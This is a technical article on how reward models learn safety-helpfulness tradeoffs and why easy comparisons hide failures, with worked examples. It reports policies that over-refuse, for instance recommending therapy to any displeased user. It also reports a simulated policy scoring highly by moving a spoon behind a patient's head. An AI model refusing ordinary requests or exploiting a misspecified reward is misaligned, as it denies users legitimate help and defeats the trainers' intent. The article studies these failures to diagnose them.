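# Confounding in learned reward models: how easy comparisons hide failures on safety and helpfulness tradeoffs

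## Reward models, comparisons and what can go wrong

A reward model scores responses to prompts. Developers train it to predict which of two responses people prefer, then use its scores to train a language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It grew out of work on video games and simulated robots, and became widely known when OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. It appeals to developers because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a rule for what makes an answer good.

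However, a choice between two answers does not include the reason for it. If the safer answer is nearly always the more helpful one too, the choices fit many different accounts of what people want. Those accounts imply different choices only on requests where the safer answer is less helpful.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the classic recipe in three steps. Developers first teach a language model to answer questions instead of just continuing text. They then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model, called the *policy* in this role, to earn high scores from the reward model. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern in 2022, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step. Recipes in 2026 have more stages, and preference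 training is one of several.

Each data point is a *comparison*, which consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking which response the labeller preferred. The labeller may be a paid worker with a page of guidelines, a user of the product or another AI model. Some forms offer a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle, while others offer eight points and no tie. Developers commonly reduce these ratings to a binary label before training, which doesn't record how much better the preferred response was or why the labeller preferred it. A difficult decision about a refusal therefore gets the same kind of label as an easy rejection of gibberish. The preferred response may also be a bad answer, since it only had to be better than the other one.

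The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the text into one number. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. To connect scores with choices, developers use the *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring one response is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

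P(y₁ beats y₂, given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every response to a given prompt does not change any predicted choice. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that this shift can vary from prompt to prompt, so comparisons within prompts do not determine how scores compare across prompts.

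Fitting means adjusting the model's parameters until the labels in the data become as probable as possible. If y⁺ is the response the labeller preferred and y⁻ the one the labeller rejected, the loss on that comparison is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

and training minimises the average loss over all comparisons. Ranking a pair correctly by three points costs 0.05, scoring both responses the same costs 0.69, and getting the order wrong by three points costs 3.05. Neither safety nor helpfulness appears anywhere in the formula. Any difference between the texts that helps to predict the labels will lower the loss, whatever the labellers' reasons were.

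To check the result, developers hold back some comparisons from training. *Aggregate accuracy* is the share of all held-out comparisons that the reward model ranks as the labellers did:

aggregate accuracy = (held-out comparisons with r(x, y⁺) > r(x, y⁻)) / (all held-out comparisons).

Random guessing would get 50%. The measure records only which response scored higher, and it weights every comparison equally. The held-out comparisons normally come from the same pool as the training data, so they contain the same mix of easy and hard cases.

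In the last step the policy writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here E is the average over prompts and the policy's responses, π is the policy, and π₀ is the language model it started from. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from the starting one, and β sets the weight of the penalty for that movement. Developers include the penalty because the score only approximates what people want, and strong optimisation tends to find responses where the approximation fails. The policy generates the responses in this step and keeps changing, so the reward model has to rank texts that may differ considerably from those in its training comparisons.

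### Dominance pairs and tradeoff pairs

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a white shirt. One response recommends blotting the stain, rinsing it in cold water and using an ordinary stain remover. The other recommends a mixture of bleach and ammonia, which gives off toxic gas and may ruin the shirt. A comparison like this is called a *dominance pair*, because one response is at least as good on both safety and helpfulness and better on one. A labeller who cares only about safety and a labeller who cares only about helpfulness will give it the same label, so we can't learn from the label how a labeller weighs safety against helpfulness.

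Suppose someone writes, "I've locked myself out of my flat. How do I pick the lock?" Most people who ask this are probably locked out, but a few want to break into someone else's home. A refusal gives a burglar no help but also leaves the tenant locked out. A full answer names the tools and explains the technique pin by pin. A careful partial answer explains roughly how such locks work, warns that beginners rarely succeed, and suggests calling the landlord or a locksmith with proof of address ready.

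The refusal and the full answer form a *tradeoff pair*, a comparison in which one response is safer and the other is more helpful, and so do the partial answer and the full answer. The refusal and the partial answer are harder to classify. If the general explanation is of no use to a burglar, the partial answer is as safe as the refusal and more helpful, so the two form a dominance pair. If it helps a burglar a little, they form a tradeoff pair. To sort comparisons this way, someone has to judge safety and helpfulness separately, and a single preference label does not record those judgements.

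OpenAI's training method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) uses roughly these three kinds of answer. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, high-level guidance that stays within safety limits, and a refusal that gives a reason and offers alternatives. The method scores safety and helpfulness separately, and a refusal that offers useful alternatives can earn a good helpfulness score. The choice depends mainly on how much a response can safely contain, whereas earlier refusal training depended on whether the request looked malicious. The model should still refuse a user who openly states a wish to do harm. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), an evaluation that keeps the task fixed and varies the intent, found language models that looked safe on average but behaved inconsistently across matched versions of a task.

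Tradeoff pairs are common in some datasets, so their share has to be measured for each one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, counted preference conflicts, which are comparisons where separate labels for separate qualities favour different responses. In BeaverTails, a public dataset of safety-related questions, the labels for helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted in 53.83% of comparisons. In HelpSteer, which covers qualities such as correctness and verbosity, the share was between 11.86% and 17.94%, rising with the number of qualities they counted.

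Where tradeoff pairs are scarce, a reward model can agree with labellers on nearly all comparisons and still misrank most of the tradeoff pairs. For example, a held-out set of 1,000 comparisons might contain 950 dominance pairs and 50 tradeoff pairs. If a reward model agrees with the labellers on 912 of the dominance pairs but only 15 of the tradeoff pairs, its aggregate accuracy is 92.7%, even though it does worse than chance on the tradeoff pairs. Getting every tradeoff pair right would raise its accuracy only to 96.2%. Scores that favour safety too heavily push the policy towards over-refusal (declining requests that are safe to answer), while scores that favour helpfulness too heavily push it towards answering requests it should decline.

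Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) report a real, though extreme, case of such a split in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained small reward models on harmlessness comparisons alone. These models ranked 98.67% of comparisons correctly on one set of test prompts that called for a refusal, but only 5.76% on prompts that called for an answer. The prompts in the second group only sound dangerous, so refusing them adds little safety, and many of the comparisons may be dominance pairs. Even so, testing only on the prompts that called for a refusal would have made these reward models look close to perfect.

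### Three things called confounding

A reward model can fail in this way even when all its labels are sound. The reason is often *confounding*, where two influences on the labels vary together in the data, often through a common cause, so their effects cannot be told apart or are mistaken for each other. People use the word for three different situations, and each needs a different remedy.

Some good qualities always occur together, while others rarely do. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of completeness and brevity, which are hard to combine, so few responses have both and the data contain little evidence about what each contributes. They also ran an experiment on truthfulness and instruction-following, whose scores have a correlation of 0.63 in the public dataset UltraFeedback. They generated labels from a fixed formula that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following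 three quarters, and built training sets in which the correlation between the two ranged from 0 to 0.9.

As the correlation between the two qualities in the training set rose, accuracy on new comparisons with the same correlation fell only slightly, from 69.3% to 67.6%. On comparisons where the two qualities conflicted, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. The gap was already 4.8 points at the start, so these comparisons are probably harder in any case, but it grew to 9.8 points. Safety and helpfulness are correlated in the same way in a dataset made up mostly of dominance pairs. Labellers want both, but the data don't determine how much of one they would give up for the other.

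A different problem arises when a common cause affects both the prompt and the judgement. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar reserve the word "confounding" for this situation, which is also its strict meaning in causal inference. For example, medical experts tend to ask about specialised topics and to like detailed answers full of jargon, so a reward model fitted to their choices may give high scores to jargon when a layperson asks about the same topic. The most important case for safety is when the common cause is the labellers' instructions. People told to test harmlessness write provocative prompts and judge the responses by harmlessness, while people told to test helpfulness write ordinary requests and judge by helpfulness. Anthropic's widely used helpfulness and harmlessness dataset is divided this way. Under this division, hardly anyone judges the answer to a risky-sounding prompt by how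 helpful it is. Such data lack overlap, the condition that every relevant combination of features occurs in the data, including combinations of labelling objective and prompt type.

"Confounding" also covers the *spurious feature*, a property of responses that predicts labels in the training data but should not decide the ranking. Length is the familiar example, and formatting is another. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) describes the simplest case, in which the true reward depends on one feature, a second feature nearly always accompanies it in the data, and fitting attributes some of the reward to the second feature. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) presents the same idea as a causal graph, with an unwanted arrow from properties such as length and style to the score.

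*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya et al., 2026) traces a model's reliance on a spurious feature to the feature's average bias towards one side of the comparisons and its correlation with the features that ought to count. The analysis concerns direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In safety data, the apologetic opening of a refusal could plausibly be such a feature. If refusals win most comparisons on dangerous prompts, that phrase alone could come to raise the score.

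Once an auditor has identified a truly irrelevant property, they know the reward model should give it zero weight. But safety and helpfulness both deserve some weight, and only people's judgements on actual tradeoffs can settle how much. Relevance can also depend on the prompt. Brevity matters more in a summary than in a short story, so a rule that removed every effect of length would remove something labellers care about.

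### Early evidence from simulated robots

The first systematic study of the problem, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), used simulated control tasks rather than language. Tien, He and colleagues fitted reward models to 52,326 comparisons in each of three tasks: reaching for a target, feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching an itch. They generated the labels from a known true reward, so they could check what the reward models had learned. The reward models were 93% to 98% accurate on held-out comparisons. But policies trained on the learned rewards succeeded in only 10% of attempts at reaching, 60% at feeding and 1% at scratching, compared with 83%, 99% and 97% for policies trained on the true reward. The learned rewards scored the failing policies above the successful ones, so a weak training algorithm does not explain the gap.

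In the feeding task, Tien and colleagues found that the true reward depended on the distance between spoon and mouth, but the reward model had learned the signed difference. The signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so moving the spoon behind the patient's head earned a higher score than feeding the patient. Most of the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front, where the two measures agree, so few comparisons could distinguish them.

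## Checking whether the comparisons can settle a tradeoff

Inspecting the recorded movements in the feeding task would have revealed the problem before any training. Developers can run the same kind of check on safety and helpfulness comparisons. An example with two weights shows how the check works and can be done by hand.

### Two weights and one kind of pair

Suppose people judge responses by two qualities only, safety and helpfulness, and that each has a numerical scale. The reward is

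r = a × safety + b × helpfulness, with true weights a = 3 and b = 1.

The ratio a/b, here 3, is the *exchange rate*, the amount of helpfulness that one unit of safety is worth. Suppose also that the Bradley-Terry model describes the labellers exactly, and that every training comparison is a dominance pair in which the better response is one unit safer and one unit more helpful, a difference of (1, 1). The better response scores a + b = 4 points higher, so labellers prefer it with probability σ(4) = 0.982.

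The labels depend on the weights only through the sum a + b. Fitting can find that the sum is about 4, but the weights (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3) all make the labels equally probable. They have the same loss and the same accuracy on held-out pairs of this kind, and adding more such pairs would not distinguish them, so the data do not *identify* the exchange rate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the general rule that, for rewards of this linear form, comparisons can identify only the directions of the weights that change the reward differences.

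The three sets of weights give very different results for a tradeoff pair, such as one where the first response is safer by 1 and less helpful by 2, a difference of (1, −2).

| Weights (a, b) | Exchange rate | Better response wins, dominance pair (1, 1) | Safer response wins, tradeoff pair (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), the true weights | 3 | 98.2% | 73.1% |
| (2, 2) | 1 | 98.2% | 11.9% |
| (1, 3) | 1/3 | 98.2% | 0.7% |

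These weights all fit the labels equally well, so the training procedure determines which ones the model learns. Developers often add a small penalty on the squares of the weights. Among all weights that sum to 4, a² + b² is smallest at (2, 2), where it is 8, compared with 10 for the true weights. Without a penalty, gradient descent that starts from (0, 0) also ends at (2, 2), because every step changes both weights by the same amount. In both cases the learned exchange rate is 1, regardless of the rate the labellers wanted.

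On a held-out set with 95% dominance pairs and 5% tradeoff pairs of the kind in the table, the fitted weights (2, 2) match 94.6% of the labels. The true weights match only 96.9%, because labellers sometimes pick the response with the lower reward. The 2.3-point gap could easily be mistaken for noise. On the tradeoff pairs alone, the fitted weights match 27% of the labels and the true weights match 73%.

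The average loss shows the problem more clearly than accuracy does here, because it also depends on how confident the wrong predictions are. It is 0.165 for the fitted weights and 0.115 for the true ones. But a developer who doesn't know the true weights can't calculate the second figure to make the comparison.

### How much one comparison can tell

So far the training set contained no tradeoff pairs. To work out how many would be enough, we need to measure how much we can learn about the weights from a comparison. The standard measure is *Fisher information*, which is how sharply the probability of the observed labels falls as the weights move away from their true values.

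Let w be the list of weights, d the difference in features between the first response and the second, and p = σ(w · d) the chance that the labeller prefers the first. Let ℓ be 1 if the labeller does prefer the first and 0 otherwise. The log-probability of the label is

ℓ log p + (1 − ℓ) log(1 − p),

and its slope with respect to the weights is (ℓ − p) d. Fisher information is the average of the slope multiplied by itself. The average of (ℓ − p)² is p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, so one comparison contributes

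I = p(1 − p) · d dᵀ.

The *outer product* d dᵀ is the grid of all products of two entries of d. For d = (1, −2), its rows are (1, −2) and (−2, 4). It shows which combinations of weights the comparison gives information about. The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when both labels are equally likely, and is near zero when almost everyone would give the same label. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares an obvious pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, whose result reveals little about either player.

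In the example, p(1 − p) is 0.0177 for a dominance pair and 0.197 for a tradeoff pair, about eleven times as much. More importantly, raising a and lowering b by the same amount changes no prediction about a dominance pair, so dominance pairs contain no information about a − b.

Information from separate comparisons adds up, and in large samples the inverse of the total gives the variances of the fitted weights. Take 10,000 comparisons, of which 500 are correctly labelled tradeoff pairs. The 9,500 dominance pairs estimate a + b with variance 1/(9,500 × 0.0177) = 0.0060. The tradeoff pairs estimate a − 2b with variance 1/(500 × 0.197) = 0.0102. Since a − b = [(a + b) + 2(a − 2b)]/3, its variance is

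(0.0060 + 4 × 0.0102)/9 = 0.0052,

which is a standard error of 0.07. The true difference is 2, so the fit would have no trouble telling (3, 1) from (2, 2), even though only one comparison in twenty is a tradeoff.

With 50 tradeoff pairs among the 10,000, the standard error is 0.21, and with 5 it is 0.67, though the large-sample formula is only a rough guide for so few labels. In about 12% of datasets with five tradeoff pairs, most of the five labels go against the true ranking, and the fitted model then misranks this kind of tradeoff. In about 21%, all five labels agree, and without a penalty the fit has no finite solution because it always improves as a − 2b becomes more extreme. Even an unlimited number of extra dominance pairs would leave the standard error at 0.67.

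### What else has to go wrong

A training set of mostly easy pairs is not enough on its own to make a reward model fail on tradeoffs. If the model has the right form and the set includes hundreds of well-labelled tradeoff pairs, training will recover the exchange rate between safety and helpfulness, no matter how many easy pairs the set also contains.

The absolute number of tradeoff pairs may simply be tiny, as in the example with five, or training may never fit them. With 5% tradeoff pairs and both weights starting at zero, the first step raises a by only 8% more than b, because the dominance pairs contribute nearly all of the slope. The weights separate later, once the model predicts the dominance pairs well. Early stopping or a heavy penalty can therefore leave the exchange rate close to what it would have been without any tradeoff data.

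The labels on the tradeoff pairs may also be wrong in a consistent direction, in which case adding more of them reduces the variance of the learned tradeoff but not its bias. The reward model may also have the wrong form. For example, it may use one set of weights when people weigh safety differently for different prompts. A real reward model also has to learn its features from text, and it may give weight to spurious features even with unlimited data of the same kind.

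### Conditions for predicting unseen judgements

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out what must hold if nobody assumes a formula for the reward. They treat the prompt and the two responses as a treatment, as in a medical trial, and the label as its outcome. The task is then to predict the label people would give to a comparison that nobody has shown them. Three conditions are enough:

- *Consistency*: the recorded label is the one this labeller would give to exactly this prompt and these responses.
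- *No unobserved confounding*: the comparisons people see have nothing to do with how they would judge any given comparison. This fails when people with different standards write different prompts and then judge the answers.
- *Positivity*: every prompt with every possible pair of responses has some chance of appearing in the data.

No dataset of text meets the positivity condition, because nearly every comparison is unique. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace it with two weaker conditions. The first is that a limited set of underlying, or *latent*, features captures everything about the texts that affects the reward. The second, overlap in latent features, is that every combination of those features, for the prompt and both responses, has some chance of appearing. If both hold, the expected label on a new comparison equals the average label on comparisons in the data with the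 same features. Where labellers pursue different objectives, the overlap must hold separately for each objective. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data do not meet this requirement.

Training only on (1, 1) pairs violates overlap. If the data include five tradeoff pairs of the kind we want to predict, they contain the needed combination, and the remaining problem is too few labels. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make the same distinction about their experiment on correlated qualities. They attribute the loss of accuracy to scarce evidence, since unlimited data would have identified the weights.

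They also stress that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the two-weight example, 500 pairs with the single difference (1, −2) settled the exchange rate for every other tradeoff as well, but only because the reward was assumed to be linear. If people accept a loss of two units of helpfulness for a unit of safety but refuse a loss of two and a half, labels on (1, −2) pairs would not show the refusal. The exchange rate can also vary between prompts. If safety has a weight of 3 on questions about drug doses and 1 on questions about locks, each topic needs its own tradeoff pairs.

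### Dominated options in choice experiments

Economists and market researchers have dealt with easy comparisons for decades. In a *stated-choice experiment*, people choose between hypothetical options, such as a 10-minute drive with a $4 toll and a 25-minute drive with a $1 toll. Researchers fit the same logistic formula to these choices. The ratio of the weights on time and money gives how much people would pay to save an hour of travel.

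Researchers in the field call the better option of a dominance pair *dominant*. Bliemer, Rose and Chorus (2017), in *Detecting dominance in stated choice data and accounting for dominance-based scale differences*, show that such options easily turn up by accident. With two options, two attributes and four levels for each attribute, 71.9% of all possible choice tasks involve no tradeoff. With four attributes, the share is 30.1%. Some researchers deliberately add a task with a dominant option to test attention. A Danish survey on travel time placed such a task sixth in a series of nine and excluded every respondent who got it wrong.

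Bliemer and colleagues simulated drivers who value an hour at $10, generating 20,000 choices for each of eight survey designs. They assumed that everyone picks a dominant option whenever there is one. In a random design where 68% of the tasks had a dominant option, the fitted weights were nearly twice their true size, and the estimated value of an hour was $10.49. A similar design without dominant options gave weights close to the true ones and a value of $9.90. Yet the standard measure of fit, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.64 for the first design and only 0.18 for the second. As with aggregate accuracy, the worse model looked better because its data had more easy cases. The estimated value of an hour was off by only about 5%, though, so the error was mainly in the size of the weights.

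A design with eight dominated tasks out of eight gave no estimate, as one would expect. Neither did a design with five out of eight, which Bliemer and colleagues found more surprising. The three remaining tasks in that design all test the same rate of five minutes per dollar, since one offers a saving of 15 minutes for $3 and the other two offer 10 minutes for $2. The fit can keep raising both weights in that proportion without changing its predictions for these three real tradeoffs, while its predictions for the dominated tasks move ever closer to certainty.

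This can happen to a reward model too. In the earlier example with 500 tradeoff pairs of (1, −2), suppose labellers pick the better response in 99.99% of dominance pairs instead of 98.2%. Even with unlimited data, the best fit is now about (6.5, 2.7), an exchange rate of 2.4. It still predicts the (1, −2) pairs perfectly. But when one response is safer by 1 and less helpful by 2.5, it gives that response a 41% chance of being preferred instead of the true 62%, and so ranks the pair wrongly. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that one set of weights explains both how people trade safety against helpfulness and how often they make mistakes on obvious choices. If that is false, a large number of dominance pairs can distort the exchange rate, even when the data includes tradeoff pairs of a single kind.

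Bliemer and colleagues also ran a real survey with 360 people. The design made up entirely of dominated tasks did produce an estimate there, $8.68 an hour, but only because respondents mistakenly chose the worse route in 22 of the 1,440 choices. The design without dominant options gave $7.33.

In principle, labellers' mistakes on dominance pairs can reveal how they trade safety against helpfulness. Suppose half of 10,000 dominance pairs differed by one unit in safety alone and half by one unit in helpfulness alone. With true weights of (3, 1), labellers would pick the worse response in 4.7% of the safety pairs and 26.9% of the helpfulness pairs. The fit would then recover a − b with a standard error of 0.07, as precise as the estimate from the 500 tradeoff pairs. But this works only if mistakes become rarer as the reward gap grows, at the rate given by the formula. If labellers instead make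 mistakes through inattention, in 2% of pairs of either type, the fit gives equal weights whatever they would choose when safety and helpfulness conflict.

Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs*, made survey choices harder by using rough prior guesses of the weights to balance the options in attractiveness. This cut the number of respondents needed for a given precision by 10% to 50%. The savings were smaller but still substantial when the guesses were badly wrong. Huber and Zwerina treat balance as only one of several design aims, which also include letting the attributes vary independently and using each level equally often.

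Bliemer and colleagues warn that too much balance can reduce efficiency, and the two-weight example shows why. If every pair were safer by 1 and less helpful by 3, labellers with weights (3, 1) would split evenly. We could infer from their labels that a = 3b, but weights of (6, 2) or even (0, 0) would fit the labels equally well. Perfectly balanced pairs therefore identify the exchange rate but not the size of the weights. The (1, 1) pairs identify the size but not the exchange rate, so a training set needs both kinds.

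### Choosing comparisons by their information

Recent work on reward models uses the same theory to decide which comparisons to send to labellers. The usual criterion, *D-optimality*, is to choose the set of comparisons whose total information matrix has the largest determinant, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. With only (1, 1) pairs, the determinant is zero. A developer who could choose freely between (1, 1) and (1, −2) pairs would split 10,000 labels evenly between them under this criterion, and the standard error of a − b would fall from 0.07 to 0.04.

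Shen and colleagues applied D-optimality to the last layer of a neural reward model, where the score is a weighted sum of learned features. They compared eight ways of choosing comparisons on Anthropic's helpful and harmless prompts, with responses from three language models. Two versions of D-optimal selection performed best and gave the most stable results. The labels came from existing reward models instead of people, and the researchers judged the new model by how well it ranked and selected responses overall. The experiment supports D-optimal selection as a way to reduce the number of labels needed in general, but it did not test tradeoff pairs separately.

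*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which selects both labellers and comparisons, points out that designs that leave out the weight p(1 − p) are not guaranteed to be optimal. In the example, a tradeoff pair looks two and a half times as informative as a dominance pair without the weight and about 28 times as informative with it, measured by the sum of the matrix's diagonal. For linear rewards, *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) proves that a design-based method comes within constant and logarithmic factors of the best possible performance. Liu and colleagues caution that these methods rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that nobody has fully studied how good the approximations are for deep networks.

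Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, question the use of D-optimality. It reduces overall uncertainty about the weights, but ranking a pair correctly requires only the sign of the reward difference. They propose asking about pairs whose confidence interval for that difference still includes zero. After training on five tradeoff pairs, a typical 95% interval for the (1, −2) pair would run from about −1 to 3, so the ranking is still uncertain. For a pair in which one response is safer by 3 and less helpful by 1, the interval is wider, from about 5 to 11, but the ranking is clear because the interval excludes zero. Zhao and Jun's methods needed fewer labels than existing ones on real and simulated data. Their argument is convincing if the only aim is to rank a known pool of pairs. But policy training also uses the size of the differences, so an auditor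 has reason to care about the weights as well.

A simpler rule, which selects pairs with a predicted probability near 50%, can fail badly here. A model with weights (1, 3) gives the safer response in the (1, −2) pair a 0.7% chance of winning. The rule would skip that pair and select another dominance pair, so the mistake would never be found. Any selection rule can pick tradeoff pairs only if the pool contains them.

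### A count to run before training

The check doesn't require a reward model. People or an AI model rate every response for safety and for helpfulness, separately and without seeing the preference label. For each comparison, subtracting the less safe response's ratings from the safer one's gives a safety difference and a helpfulness difference. The next step is to count the comparisons with each combination of differences. The table shows the exchange rate between safety and helpfulness at which the two responses in each combination would tie.

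| Lead in safety | 4 less helpful | 2 less helpful | 1 less helpful | At least as helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 4 | 2 | 1 | dominance pair |
| 2 units | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | dominance pair |

Pairs with equal safety ratings go in a separate row, since they involve no tradeoff either. If labellers mostly choose the safer response in a cell, their exchange rate is above the number shown, and if they mostly choose the more helpful one, it is below. With a true rate of 3, the safer response would win 73% of the time in the cell marked 2 in the top row and 27% in the cell marked 4. Many pairs in both cells would therefore show directly that the rate is between 2 and 4, whereas pairs in only the first cell would show that it is above 2, and estimating how far above would depend on the logistic formula.

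For a sense of what to expect, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar calculate the share of tradeoff pairs when the two differences follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ:

share of tradeoff pairs = 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π.

Two uncorrelated qualities favor different responses in 50% of pairs. A correlation of 0.9 still gives 14%, and the share falls to 5% only when the correlation reaches 0.988. A very low share therefore suggests that someone filtered or generated the pairs so that one response is better at everything. The share may also be low because the rating scale is coarse, which makes small tradeoffs look like ties on one quality.

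Rating errors matter most where true tradeoffs are rare. Suppose a dataset has five true tradeoffs and 9,995 dominance pairs. If raters mistake 2% of the dominance pairs for tradeoffs, the count will include about 200 false cases, so someone should read the pairs counted as tradeoffs before trusting the total. The count should also be broken down by type of prompt and by the instructions the labellers followed, because even a large total may include no tradeoffs from some groups, such as risky-sounding prompts that nobody judged for helpfulness.

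You can turn counts into a standard error by choosing a few plausible sets of weights and adding up p(1 − p) · d dᵀ over the comparisons, as in the example. There, the standard error of a − b is roughly 1.5 divided by the square root of the number of tradeoff pairs, so about 56 pairs bring it down to 0.2. A real model needs at least that many. According to Liu and colleagues, a language model with seven billion parameters typically represents a text by 4,096 numbers, many of which may vary with safety. If every safer response in the tradeoff cells is a flat refusal, for instance, the comparisons can't separate the value of safety from the value of an apology, so those cells should also contain careful partial answers.

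## Choosing and labelling comparisons: how the easy ones come to dominate

A developer can find out whether tradeoff pairs are scarce by counting them, and how people collected the data usually explains why. Someone wrote the prompts, a person or program picked two responses to each, labellers answered a particular question about the responses, and the developer discarded some of the labels. Tradeoff pairs can be lost at any of these steps. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data are a good historical example, because Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe each step in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and say which one they would change.

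### Who writes the prompts and which responses they see

Anthropic hired crowdworkers through Mechanical Turk and Upwork to chat with its models, most of which had 52 billion parameters. Early on, about 20 people produced around 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues chose which workers to keep mainly by reading their conversations for variety and sophistication, and did not check how well the workers' labels agreed. At each turn the worker saw two responses and picked one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

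Workers on the helpfulness task wrote ordinary requests, while workers on the harmlessness task, called red-teaming, wrote provocative ones, such as a request for help with a bank robbery. Questions like the locked-out tenant's fall between the two. Workers could write such questions, but red-teamers had reason to ask for something worse, and workers seeking help had little reason to write a request that could be mistaken for a burglar's. Refusing to help plan a robbery doesn't deprive any honest user of help, so a comparison based on that request doesn't test how much legitimate help a labeller would give up for safety.

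Even a well-chosen prompt doesn't produce a comparison between a refusal and an answer if both responses refuse or both comply. If a model refuses a prompt with probability q, two independent responses from it will include one refusal and one answer with probability 2q(1 − q). That probability is 50% at q = 0.5 but only 9.5% at q = 0.95. A developer who samples from a model that nearly always refuses or nearly always answers will therefore see few of the pairs that could correct that behavior.

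Selecting good responses before anyone labels them further narrows the range of responses being compared. For part of their data, Bai and colleagues had the model write several responses, usually 16, and kept the one that an earlier reward model scored highest. Suppose one response in five is a refusal and the reward model always scores refusals above answers. Ordinary sampling then pairs a refusal with an answer 32% of the time, compared with 5% when both responses are the best of 16.

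Pairing the best response with the worst also makes tradeoff pairs, in which each response is better on one quality, less common. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, describe UltraFeedback as a dataset in which an automatic rater scores several responses on several qualities and the highest-scoring response is paired with the lowest-scoring one. If four responses vary independently on two equally weighted qualities, with normally distributed scores, two picked at random form a tradeoff pair half the time. The best and worst of the four by total score form one only about a fifth of the time, because a response with a much higher total tends to be better on both qualities.

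Anthropic collected its data in three batches, with better models each time. The base batch has 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. The second batch, which used best-of-16 selection, has 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 from red-teaming. The last batch, from models that Anthropic retrained roughly every week, has 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and none from red-teaming. So about 95% of the red-teaming comparisons came from the weakest model, and very few came from the models most capable of a careful partial answer.

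The comparisons became harder as the models improved. Bai and colleagues' final reward model agreed with 74% of held-out labels in the base batch, 70% in the second and 67% in the third. They attribute the decline to the difficulty of telling good responses apart. That explanation gives no reason to think the later batches contained more tradeoffs.

### What labellers are asked to judge

Bai and colleagues gave workers no detailed definition of helpful or harmful. They asked them to choose the more helpful and honest response on the helpfulness task, and the more *harmful* one on the red-teaming task. A refusal paired with a working robbery plan involves a tradeoff, because the plan is more helpful to the person who asked but also more harmful. The red-teaming label records only which response is more harmful. The helpfulness label records which is more helpful and honest, and workers had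 no instruction to mark down a response for being risky.

The dataset therefore weighs safety against helpfulness in two ways. In one task's labels, safety outweighs any amount of helpfulness, and in the other's it counts for nothing. Neither weighting reflects anyone's opinion about lock-picking. A reward model that can recognise which task a prompt came from can fit both sets of labels, but it has to guess on prompts that resemble both tasks. Reward models trained mainly on one task scored far below chance on the other, which shows that the two sets of labels conflict.

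When red-teaming workers choose the more harmful of two responses, they also identify the less harmful one, so no information is lost on the first turn. But the conversation continues from the response they chose, so every later comparison follows the more harmful of two replies. At about four comparisons per conversation, these later comparisons make up roughly three quarters of the red-teaming data.

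Bai and colleagues believe this choice made it difficult to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. Earlier in the project, many of their trained policies gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. They think this happened because a policy can score very well on red-teaming prompts with something like "I can't answer that", which only requires recognising a harmful request, whereas helpfulness takes longer to learn. During training, the policy's harmlessness scores climbed to the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data while its helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range.

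They thought more red-teaming data of the same kind would not have helped much. If a flat refusal counts as the least harmful response, it is easy to learn and hard to improve on. They wanted the model to act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why the request is harmful and perhaps talking the person out of it. Beyond the first turn, the data had no examples where such a response won the comparison. As a partial remedy, they used a larger share of helpfulness prompts when training the policy. They advised others to let workers pick the response that moves the conversation in a better direction.

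That advice is sensible, but Bai and colleagues based it on a diagnosis of the problem and had not yet tested it by collecting data that way. The approach can also cause labelling errors, which some workers made in early trials because they found it confusing to provoke harm while choosing the least harmful response.

### Which labels the developer throws away

Anthropic's form let workers say how strongly they preferred a response. Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison marked with the weakest preference and gave the rest equal weight. Other developers discard comparisons on which labellers disagree. The published version of HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses from NVIDIA, has about 10,000 comparisons, compared with about 12,000 when the high-disagreement ones are included.

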